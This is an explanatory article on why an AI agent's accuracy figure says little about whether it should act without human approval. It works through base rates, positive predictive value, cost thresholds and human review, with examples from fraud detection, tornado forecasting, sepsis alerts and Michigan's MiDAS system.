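# Why a high accuracy figure does not justify letting an AI agent act on its own

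## What does an accuracy figure measure?

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system classifies or handles correctly. Researchers report it for spam filters, medical tests, weather forecasts and AI agents. An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment such as a web browser, a company's files or a bank's records. An agent that gets 990 of 1,000 test cases right has an accuracy of 99%. Whether it should act without a person checking what it does depends on four things that the accuracy figure doesn't measure: how common the cases calling for action are, how much harm each kind of mistake does, how often the agent is right when it acts, and what would happen if it did not act.

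Autonomy here means permission to take an action without a person approving it first, and it comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines it more broadly, as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and sorts agents by the user's remaining role. An *operator* directs the work and must approve anything the agent suggests before the agent does it. A *collaborator* plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it cannot continue alone, for instance because it lacks a password or needs a signature for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Engineers have used such scales for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework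 (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these five roles, traces them back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely.

Permission in this sense applies to particular actions. A bank might let an agent text a customer a warning on its own but require a clerk's approval before it freezes the customer's account. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each step, and a weaker one can run unattended on simple, well-defined tasks. If they are right, even an excellent result on a capability test is not enough to decide how much autonomy an agent should have.

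### The four possible outcomes

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent. An agent examines every account and freezes those it judges fraudulent, without a clerk's review. It freezes 99% of the fraudulent accounts and leaves 99% of the honest ones alone. Each account falls into one of four cells: fraudulent and frozen, fraudulent and left alone, honest and frozen, or honest and left alone. The same four cells, defined by whether the system should act and whether it does, describe any system that decides between acting and holding back.

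| | Account is fraudulent | Account is honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent freezes it** | 990 (true positives) | 9,990 (false positives) | 10,980 |
| **Agent leaves it alone** | 10 (false negatives) | 989,010 (true negatives) | 989,020 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

When an agent acts on a false positive, it takes an *unwarranted action*, in this example freezing an honest customer's account. A false negative is a *missed action*, where the agent should have acted but didn't. Each standard rate is one cell of the confusion matrix divided by a total.

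| Term | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that have the condition | (true positives + false negatives) ÷ all cases |
| Sensitivity | Share of cases with the condition that the system flags | true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) |
| Specificity | Share of cases without the condition that the system leaves alone | true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives) |
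| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that have the condition | true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) |
| False omission rate | Share of unflagged cases that have the condition | false negatives ÷ (false negatives + true negatives) |

The miss rate is one minus the sensitivity, and the false positive rate is one minus the specificity. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the 990 fraudulent accounts that were frozen. Sensitivity is their share of all fraudulent accounts, while positive predictive value is their share of all frozen accounts. For an agent that acts on its flags, positive predictive value is the share of its actions that were warranted.

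Accuracy is the sum of the two correct cells divided by the total number of accounts. Here that is (990 + 989,010) / 1,000,000, or 99%. An agent that never freezes anything would be wrong about the 1,000 fraudulent accounts and right about the other 999,000, so its accuracy would be 99.9%. A bank that chose between the two agents on accuracy would therefore pick the second, even though it does nothing to stop fraud.

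This result comes from the low base rate, which is plausible. The Fraud Detection Handbook, an online textbook, assumes the same 0.1% when it warns readers against judging fraud detectors by their share of correct classifications. The effect also occurs at somewhat higher base rates. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, constructed a test set of 10,000 cases in which 100 had the condition. A screening model that found 80 of the 100 had an accuracy of 94.9%, while a rule that never flagged anything had 99.0%.

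Agents with the same accuracy can act very differently. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts are fraudulent. An agent that freezes all 1,000 along with 10,000 honest accounts makes 10,000 errors, so it is 99% accurate. An agent that freezes 9,000 honest accounts and misses all 1,000 fraudulent ones also makes 10,000 errors, so it is 99% accurate too.

### How the mix of cases enters the figure

The reason lies in the arithmetic. The true positives are the cases with the condition multiplied by the sensitivity, and the true negatives are the cases without it multiplied by the specificity. Adding the two and dividing by the number of cases gives

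accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

Accuracy is therefore an average of two rates, weighted by the mix of cases. For the account-freezing agent, the sum is 0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.99. The first term, which represents the fraud the agent catches, contributes about a tenth of a percentage point. If the agent missed every fraud and treated honest accounts as before, its accuracy would fall only from 99% to 98.9%.

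Accuracy can therefore also change while the system stays the same. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, give the example of the exercise electrocardiogram, a stress test for coronary disease. In a study of 350 patients, it had a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 91%. At those rates, its accuracy is 89.4% if 5% of patients have the disease, 75.5% if half do, and 63.1% if 90% do. Its accuracy in the study was 71.1% because 65% of the patients had the disease, so that figure depends as much on the researchers' choice of patients as on the test.

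The account-freezing agent is an exception. Grunau and Linn point out that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, accuracy is the same at every base rate. The agent would score 99% whether a bank had no fraud or half its accounts were fraudulent. This stable score is not reassuring, because in the first bank every account the agent froze would belong to an honest customer, while in the second only one in a hundred would.

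Comparing accuracy across test sets can be even more misleading. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) gives a constructed example from chemistry, where models predict properties such as whether a compound is toxic. One model is tested on two sets, with positive cases making up 90% of the first and 60% of the second. Its sensitivity and specificity are both lower on the second set, so it has unambiguously done worse, yet its accuracy is higher.

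### Finley's tornadoes and the complaint in machine learning

Meteorologists met this problem in 1884. From March to May, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He then published the percentages of correct forecasts, which exceeded 95%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He forecast no tornado 2,703 times and was right 2,680 times; tornadoes occurred the other 23 times. In total, 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts were correct, or 96.6%.

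Two months after the paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that it contained a "serious fallacy". A forecaster who wrote "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have scored 98.2%.

Finley's forecasts were less accurate than the constant forecast, but only they could have been of use to anybody, because they gave warning on 28 of the 51 occasions when a tornado came and the constant forecast would have given warning on none. That November, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better score, sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which gives Finley 0.523 and the constant forecast zero. Peirce's score does not depend on the base rate. This makes it fairer for comparing methods, but it also means the score cannot show that 72 of Finley's 100 tornado warnings were false alarms. Peirce also wrote down a formula for the average profit per forecast, which includes the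 costs of errors that accuracy ignores.

Finley received reports from more than 800 stations but thought these were too few to cover the territory, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer in each case. If a bank never discovers a fraud, it will count the agent's decision to leave the account alone as correct.

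Machine learning researchers adopted the same scoring method a century later, and Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) objected to it in *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*. Induction algorithms are programs that learn classification rules from examples, and researchers commonly ranked them by accuracy on shared data sets. After analysing standard algorithms on standard benchmark data, the three reported "serious concerns" about the practice and doubted the conclusions that such studies could support. They were criticising the use of accuracy to rank algorithms in research, which is a more modest use than deciding whether to hand over control of bank accounts. Provost and Fawcett brought the argument closer to that second use in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. They wrote that evaluation by accuracy assumes that the classes are fairly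 balanced, that their proportions stay constant, and that both kinds of error are equally serious. They gave the search for defrauded accounts as an example of a task with unbalanced classes, and noted that when the ratio is 999 to 1, a rule that always picks the common class, as the do-nothing agent does, is 99.9% accurate.

Provost and colleagues' preferred remedy was ROC analysis, a method from signal detection theory. Many classifiers produce a score for each case, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Lowering the threshold catches more of the cases with the condition but also raises more false alarms. An ROC graph plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The system's *operating point* is the pair of error rates at the threshold in use. In another constructed scenario from Baygin and colleagues, one case in ten had the condition. One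 threshold gave a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80.7%, and a higher threshold on the same scores gave 78% and 96.3%. By the formula above, accuracy is about 82% at the first threshold and 94% at the second. The same model is more accurate at the higher threshold but misses 22% of the cases with the condition, compared with 5% at the lower one.

### What counts as a positive case

All these rates except accuracy depend on which cases count as positive, and for AI agents that depends on the decision being made. When the agent decides whether to act, a positive case is one that requires action, such as a fraudulent account. Many agents also have a *permission check*, an automatic classifier that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. For the check, a positive case is a dangerous action.

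The same event can be a false positive under one convention and a false negative under the other. Suppose the agent proposes to freeze an honest customer's account, the bank regards such a freeze as dangerous, and the check allows it. The agent has made a false positive and the check a false negative. The check makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless action, which causes some delay. The check's false omission rate is the share of allowed actions that are dangerous, which matters to anyone who relies on the check.

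Accuracy stays the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped, so the figure doesn't show whether someone has confused them. Baygin and colleagues score a table of 1,000 cases, 50 in one class and 950 in the other, twice, swapping which class counts as positive. Accuracy is 97% both times. From their counts, sensitivity is 80% with the small class as positive and about 98% with the large one. Saying that a check has "98% sensitivity" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it catches 98% of dangerous actions or passes 98% of safe ones.

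### Task success rates

Developers usually test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and report the share of tasks the agent completes. Feng and colleagues mention OSWorld, with 369 computer tasks in common web and desktop applications, and TheAgentCompany, with 175 tasks typical of work at a software company. This success rate is an accuracy figure because it is the number of tasks the agent handled correctly divided by the total, even though the agent, unlike a fraud detector, has no condition to detect.

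An accuracy figure depends on the mix of tasks in the benchmark. An agent that completes 90% of routine tasks and 30% of unusual ones scores 84% on a benchmark where nine tasks in ten are routine, but 60% on one split evenly between the two. The benchmark's designers choose this mix, and it may differ from the mix in the deployer's own work.

A second limitation is that accuracy may not measure whether an agent refrains from acting when it should. If every task in a benchmark calls for action, accuracy equals sensitivity and does not depend on specificity, so an agent that acts on everything is not penalized for it. Where scoring is all-or-nothing, an agent that stops and reports that it cannot proceed gets the same zero as one that deletes the wrong files.

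Feng and colleagues accept that capability benchmarks cannot measure autonomy, and they propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, the evaluators class it at the observer level. If it falls short, a standby user begins to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then by giving advice, until the agent reaches the threshold. This procedure is useful for finding the least human involvement the agent needs to complete its tasks, but the threshold is itself a success rate on a benchmark. An agent could pass it by completing 99% of the tasks unaided and still do serious damage in the other 1%. A developer who took the resulting level as permission to deploy the agent without approval would again be treating a high accuracy figure as sufficient reason to let an agent act on its own.

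## How can an accurate agent be wrong most times it acts?

The account-freezing agent freezes 10,980 accounts, of which 990 are fraudulent. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its actions that were warranted, is 990 / 10,980, or about 9%. The other 9,990 accounts belong to honest customers. So although the agent classifies 99% of accounts correctly, it makes about ten wrongful freezes for every warranted one.

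The agent is almost always right when it leaves an account alone, since only 10 of those 989,020 accounts are fraudulent, a false omission rate of 0.001%. Freezes make up about 1% of its decisions, so they hardly affect its overall accuracy.

The PPV is low because there are 999 honest accounts for each fraudulent one, so a mistake on 1% of the honest accounts produces about ten wrongful freezes per fraudulent account. Catching more fraud would barely raise the PPV. If the agent caught all 1,000 fraudulent accounts, its PPV would be 1,000 / 10,990, or 9.1%.

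Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the same result for any base rate. It converts the probability of a flag given fraud, which a test can measure, into the probability of fraud given a flag, which the bank needs to know before it freezes anything. The agent rightly freezes a share of all accounts equal to the base rate times the sensitivity. It wrongly freezes a share equal to one minus the base rate, times one minus the specificity. PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

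PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

For the agent this is 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.00999), or about 0.09. In the table below, which covers a million accounts, sensitivity and specificity stay at 99% and only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Fraudulent accounts frozen | Honest accounts frozen | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
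| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 91.7% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50.0% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% | 99% |

A flag is still strong evidence of fraud. It multiplies the odds of fraud by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99. The odds rise from 1 to 999 before the flag to 99 to 999 after it, which is again a probability of 9%. A frozen account is about ninety times as likely to be fraudulent as an account picked at random, so the agent's flags would give a fraud investigator a very good list of accounts to check. Whether 9% is enough to justify a freeze depends on how much harm a wrongful freeze does.

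### Tests that do worse than the base rate

Psychologists were debating this problem in the 1950s, when clinicians used patterns of test answers and cutoff scores to help diagnose and treat patients. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that such a tool is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the clinician could make from the base rates alone. They wrote that it was difficult or impossible to tell whether the great majority of published tools met this standard.

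When the condition is rare, deciding from the base rate alone means never acting. Compared with that policy, an agent gains one correct decision for each true positive and loses one for each false positive, so it meets Meehl and Rosen's standard only if its PPV is above 50%. The account-freezing agent gains 990 correct decisions and loses 9,990, so it is less accurate than the do-nothing agent. However, the standard counts false positives and false negatives equally, and Finley's tornado warnings were of some use even though they also failed it.

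Doctors misjudge PPV even when given all the numbers. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, studied how physicians use mammograms to decide whether to biopsy a breast mass. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Eddy told American physicians that 1% of the women had cancer, that a mammogram detected 80% of cancers, and that it was falsely positive in 9.6% of women without cancer. About 95 in 100 physicians put the probability of cancer after a positive result at around 75%. But of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, while about 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so the correct probability is 8 in 103, or just under 8%.

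*Reasoning with probabilities* (2011), a post on the blog Pannell Discussions, describes a similar question put to 24 doctors, with a base rate of 0.8%. Four came close to the correct answer, and the most common answer was 90%. In both experiments the most common answer was near the test's sensitivity, so many doctors seem to have estimated how often the test is positive when cancer is present, instead of answering the question they were asked. A manager who knows only that an agent is "99% accurate" has less information than these doctors, who were told the base rate.

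### How low the false positive rate has to be

Rearranging the formula gives the false positive rate an agent needs in order to reach a chosen PPV:

false positive rate = sensitivity × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

With fraud in 1 account in 1,000 and a sensitivity of 99%, the requirements are strict.

| PPV wanted | False positive rate needed | Honest accounts frozen | Accuracy |
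|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.099% | 990 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.011% | 110 | 99.988% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 10 | 99.998% |

The original agent is wrong in ten out of eleven freezes. An agent that is wrong in only one out of a hundred differs from it in accuracy by less than one percentage point. Rounding accuracy to the nearest whole number removes most of that difference.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out this requirement for programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson assumed a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from two attempted intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. A drop in the detection rate from 100%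 to 70% matters much less. With false alarms at 1 in 100,000, it reduces the share of alarms that are real from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions.

Axelsson then compared the requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. A few came close to the required rate. The detectors are long out of date, and Axelsson admitted that the intrusion rate was an assumption, but the arithmetic applies to anything that screens a large volume of mostly harmless events, including a permission check on a coding agent. Axelsson expected the problem to grow, because faster computers produce more log records and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

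Axelsson suggested, based on studies of operators in power stations and mills, that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Once they ignore it, its false positives do little direct harm. But an agent with permission to act on its own will act on every false positive.

The obvious remedy is to gather more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies", rejecting both acting on every signal, which is costly when hackers are rare, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector useless. Suppose the bank ran a second test with the same error rates on the 10,980 flagged accounts, and the two tests made their mistakes independently. The second test would flag about 980 of the fraudulent accounts and 100 of the honest ones, for a PPV of 91%. Independence is hard to achieve, however. An honest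 customer who suddenly sends a large sum abroad may look like a fraudster to both tests, and running the same model twice may repeat the mistake.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have measured the PPV of a model that predicts sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to severe infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model regularly updates each patient's risk score and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. Staff then decide what to do, so the model has no autonomy in the sense used here.

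In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, which is its PPV. Epic replied, in a statement carried by TechTarget, that the researchers had chosen a threshold that "casts a wide net" and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, and one of the researchers objected in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's definition relied on billing codes alone.

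A later study, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, using the threshold that Epic recommended. The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, a PPV of 7.6%. Yet by the study's counts, the model classified 93% of visits correctly, which hides how often its alerts were wrong. A model that never raised an alert would have classified 97% correctly. PPV rises to 31.4% if sepsis at any point in the hospital stay counts, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

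In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. To make the results comparable, they set the threshold in each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

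| Health system | Sepsis rate | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

The new version is better than the old one, which had a PPV of 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity, but about three in four of its alerts were still false at the best site. MetroHealth had the highest specificity, with a false positive rate a third of Oregon's, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

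These figures treat a whole hospital stay as one case, although the model scores a patient many times during a stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated PPV both ways for 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. Per stay, it was 14.5%, or about 6 false alerts for each true one. When they assessed predictions hour by hour, counting an alert as true only if sepsis followed within eight hours, it was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. For an agent, the relevant PPV is the one for each occasion on which it can act. An agent that re-examines every bank account daily, for example, has another chance to freeze an honest customer's account each time.

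### Fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. According to a federal court opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, a lawsuit brought by claimants, the system flagged a claim and generated a questionnaire for the claimant. It then made a decision using logic trees (fixed sequences of if-then rules), sent a notice of the fraud finding and began collecting money. People could carry out some of these steps, but in many cases the system carried out all of them.

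A fraud finding requires that the claimant was overpaid and intended to deceive. The software had a poor way of establishing intent. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the software found fraud when a claimant failed to return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the system sometimes never sent the questionnaire, or sent it to an online account the claimant no longer used.

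The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from a first, partial review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that 93% of the findings the state had re-examined were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) put the number of cases reviewed at 22,427. The 93% figure is one minus PPV. The error rate across all benefit claims would probably be far lower, because it would also include the claims MiDAS rightly left alone.

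The completed review gives a somewhat lower figure. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. In the other 22,589, the computer had started the case and then referred it to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44%. If the review was correct, PPV was 15% for the computer alone and 56% where an investigator was involved. This doesn't prove that the investigators caused the difference, because the system may have sent them a different kind of case.

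Most of the reversals concerned people who had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so the software had often detected a real overpayment and wrongly called it fraud. An accuracy figure for detecting overpayments would not have revealed this error. A low base rate is only part of the explanation, because a rule that treats an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of intent would produce false positives at almost any base rate. The fraud findings led to seized wages, foreclosures and bankruptcies (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting the system issue fraud findings, and staff have decided every case since. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

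### Do sensitivity and specificity carry over?

An evaluator might object that PPV is the wrong figure to report because it changes with each deployment's base rate. On this view, sensitivity and specificity are properties of the system itself, so the evaluator should publish those and let each deployer calculate PPV from its own base rate.

The objection is right that a PPV measured at one bank will be misleading at another bank with a different rate of fraud. But sensitivity and specificity also depend on which cases the system handles. Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect. A test detects advanced disease more easily than early disease, and it gives more false positives among people with a similar illness than among healthy people.

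Tuttle and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be. They applied one model, with one threshold, to patients of different ages.

| Age group | Sepsis rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Actual PPV | PPV predicted from overall rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% | 3.4% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% | 27.3% |

The last column shows how reliable a deployer would expect alerts to be after following the evaluator's advice, using the model's overall sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 87.6% with the right base rate for each group. Alerts were actually less reliable for older patients than for younger ones, although by this calculation they should have been far more reliable. Sepsis was ten times as common among the older patients, but the false positive rate was forty times as high, presumably because many sick old people resemble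 sepsis patients on the measurements the model uses.

Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version of the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. In Wong and colleagues' study, specificity ranged from 83% to 96% at the same sensitivity, even though each health system had tuned the model to its own patients. Sensitivity can also change. In the intrusion detection tests that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were of a kind new to the detectors. Fraudsters also change their methods, so a bank should expect its agent's sensitivity to fall over time.

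The formula is still useful for checking whether a proposed agent could reach an acceptable PPV. If a bank's fraud rate is 1 in 10,000, no plausible spectrum effect will give an agent with a 1% false positive rate an acceptable PPV. But to decide whether to let an agent act, the bank needs the PPV on its own accounts, which it can measure beforehand. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the sepsis model while it ran in "silent" mode, producing scores that clinical teams never saw. A bank could likewise have the agent list the accounts it would freeze, then investigate a random sample and count how many are fraudulent.

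## How sure should an agent be before it acts?

Suppose the bank's sample confirms a PPV of 9%. To decide whether the agent should freeze the accounts it flags, the bank must weigh the harm from two kinds of mistake. Let U be the extra harm from an unwarranted action (freezing an honest customer's account instead of leaving it alone), and let M be the extra harm from a missed action (leaving a fraudulent account alone instead of freezing it).

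Take an account that has probability p of being fraudulent. If the agent freezes it, the customer is honest with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost (the average over many such accounts) is (1 − p) × U. If the agent leaves it alone, the expected cost is p × M. Freezing costs no more than leaving the account alone when

(1 − p) × U ≤ p × M

Adding p × U to both sides gives U ≤ p × (U + M). Dividing by U + M gives the *action threshold*, the probability above which acting has the lower expected cost:

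p ≥ U ÷ (U + M)

Suppose a wrongful freeze costs the bank and the customer a combined $200, and a missed fraud costs $1,000. Freezing an account is then worthwhile only if the probability of fraud is above 200 / 1,200, or 16.7%. For the flagged accounts, that probability is only 9%.

| Policy | Cost of wrongful freezes | Cost of missed frauds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze every flagged account | 9,990 × $200 | 10 × $1,000 | $2,008,000 |
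| Freeze nothing | $0 | 1,000 × $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The 99% accurate agent does twice as much damage as having no agent at all.

The bank can reach this conclusion without knowing the exact costs, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of U to M. The flagged accounts include about ten honest customers for each fraudster, so freezing them all pays only if a missed fraud costs more than about ten times as much as a wrongful freeze. If a missed fraud costs $1,000, for example, a wrongful freeze would have to cost less than $99.

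The 9% is an average over all flagged accounts, but the threshold applies to each account separately. If an agent could reliably estimate the probability of fraud for each account, it could freeze only those above 16.7%. This would cost less than either policy in the table, provided some accounts were above that threshold.

### Thresholds in medicine and machine learning

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this kind of threshold in 1975, for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the derivation. B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating a patient who doesn't. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), which equals H ÷ (H + B). This is the formula above, with H as the harm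 from an unwarranted action and B as the loss from a missed one. If a treatment does nine times as much good to the sick as harm to the healthy, the doctor should give it when the probability of disease is above 10%.

The model makes strong simplifying assumptions. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list several in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, including that the patient has at most one illness and that an effective treatment for it exists. They add that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and difficulty measuring how good or bad an outcome is. They defend the method because it gives a team a common reference point, and because varying the estimates shows whether the conclusion holds. The bank can vary its estimate of U in the same way. If every plausible estimate is above $99, its staff can disagree about the exact figure and still agree not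 to freeze every flagged account.

Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have made little use of the model because its thresholds seemed implausibly different from the ones doctors act on. One explanation they offer is double counting. The formula multiplies the probability of disease by the harm the disease does, so the estimate of harm must not already include that probability. A bank would make the same mistake if it estimated M as the average loss across all flagged accounts instead of only the fraudulent ones. Most flagged accounts are honest and lose nothing, so that average already reflects how rare fraud is, and multiplying it by p would count the rarity twice.

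Elkan (2001) derived the threshold for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, so they implicitly use a threshold of 50%. The formula gives 50% only when U equals M, so these algorithms treat both kinds of error as equally serious, the same assumption that Provost and Fawcett found in evaluation by accuracy.

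The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's illustration, a bank decides whether to refuse a card transaction. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. If the bank approves the transaction, it loses the full amount if the transaction is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it is legitimate. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 purchase if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 purchase if it is above 4%, so it can be rational to refuse a large transaction that is very probably legitimate.

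An agent has no threshold to apply if nobody has stated one of the costs. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which a college must decide whether to give extra support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold is 9.1%. In another version, the researchers replaced the first cost with an irrelevant remark about how long the support takes. The correct response to that version is to report the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. A deployer who tells an agent to "freeze accounts that look fraudulent" has left out both costs.

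### Asking a person

The bank's third option is to have the agent escalate flagged accounts to a reviewer. Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right and costs $10 a case. The agent sends over all 10,980 flagged accounts, and the reviewer freezes the 990 fraudulent ones and clears the rest. Review costs $109,800 and the 10 frauds that the agent never flagged cost $10,000. The total is about $120,000, less than an eighth of the cost of doing nothing, even though the agent is no more accurate than before.

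The same reasoning as before shows when the agent should ask. Let c be the cost of asking. Acting without asking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × U, so the agent should act alone only when

(1 − p) × U < c

The agent should act without asking only when its chance of error, 1 − p, times the cost of the error, U, is below the cost of asking, c. This means p must be above 1 − c/U, which is 95% when U is $200 and c is $10. Similarly, the agent should leave an account alone without asking only when p times the cost of wrongly leaving it alone, M, is below c. This means p must be below c/M, which is 1% when M is $1,000.

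| Probability of fraud | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | Leave the account alone |
| 1% to 95% | Ask the reviewer |
| Above 95% | Freeze without asking |

The probability of fraud needed for the agent to act alone has risen from 16.7% to 95% because the alternative is now a $10 review, which is much better than leaving the account alone. Even the 91% PPV that two independent tests would give is too low. About 9% of those freezes would be wrongful, and the average cost over all the freezes would be $18.50 each, which is more than the cost of a review. For an account with a 9% chance of fraud, the bank should pay up to about $90 for a review, since that is the expected cost of leaving the account alone. If a review cost more than $167, it would not be worthwhile at any probability of fraud.

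Engineers have studied this third option, called the "reject option", since the early days of pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for declining to classify a case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and declining as a loss of c, the system should answer only when the probability of the positive class is above 1 − c or below c. When c is 0.2, the system should give a positive answer at any probability above 80%, so it should treat 88% and 96% the same way. Its probabilities therefore only need to be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the thresholds.

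Pauker and Kassirer reached a similar rule for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). If the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold", the doctor should withhold treatment. If it is above a "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing, and between the two, the doctor should test first. The thresholds account for test errors and for harm to the patient from testing, both of which narrow the range in which testing is worthwhile. Mistakes by human reviewers likewise narrow the range in which human review is worthwhile.

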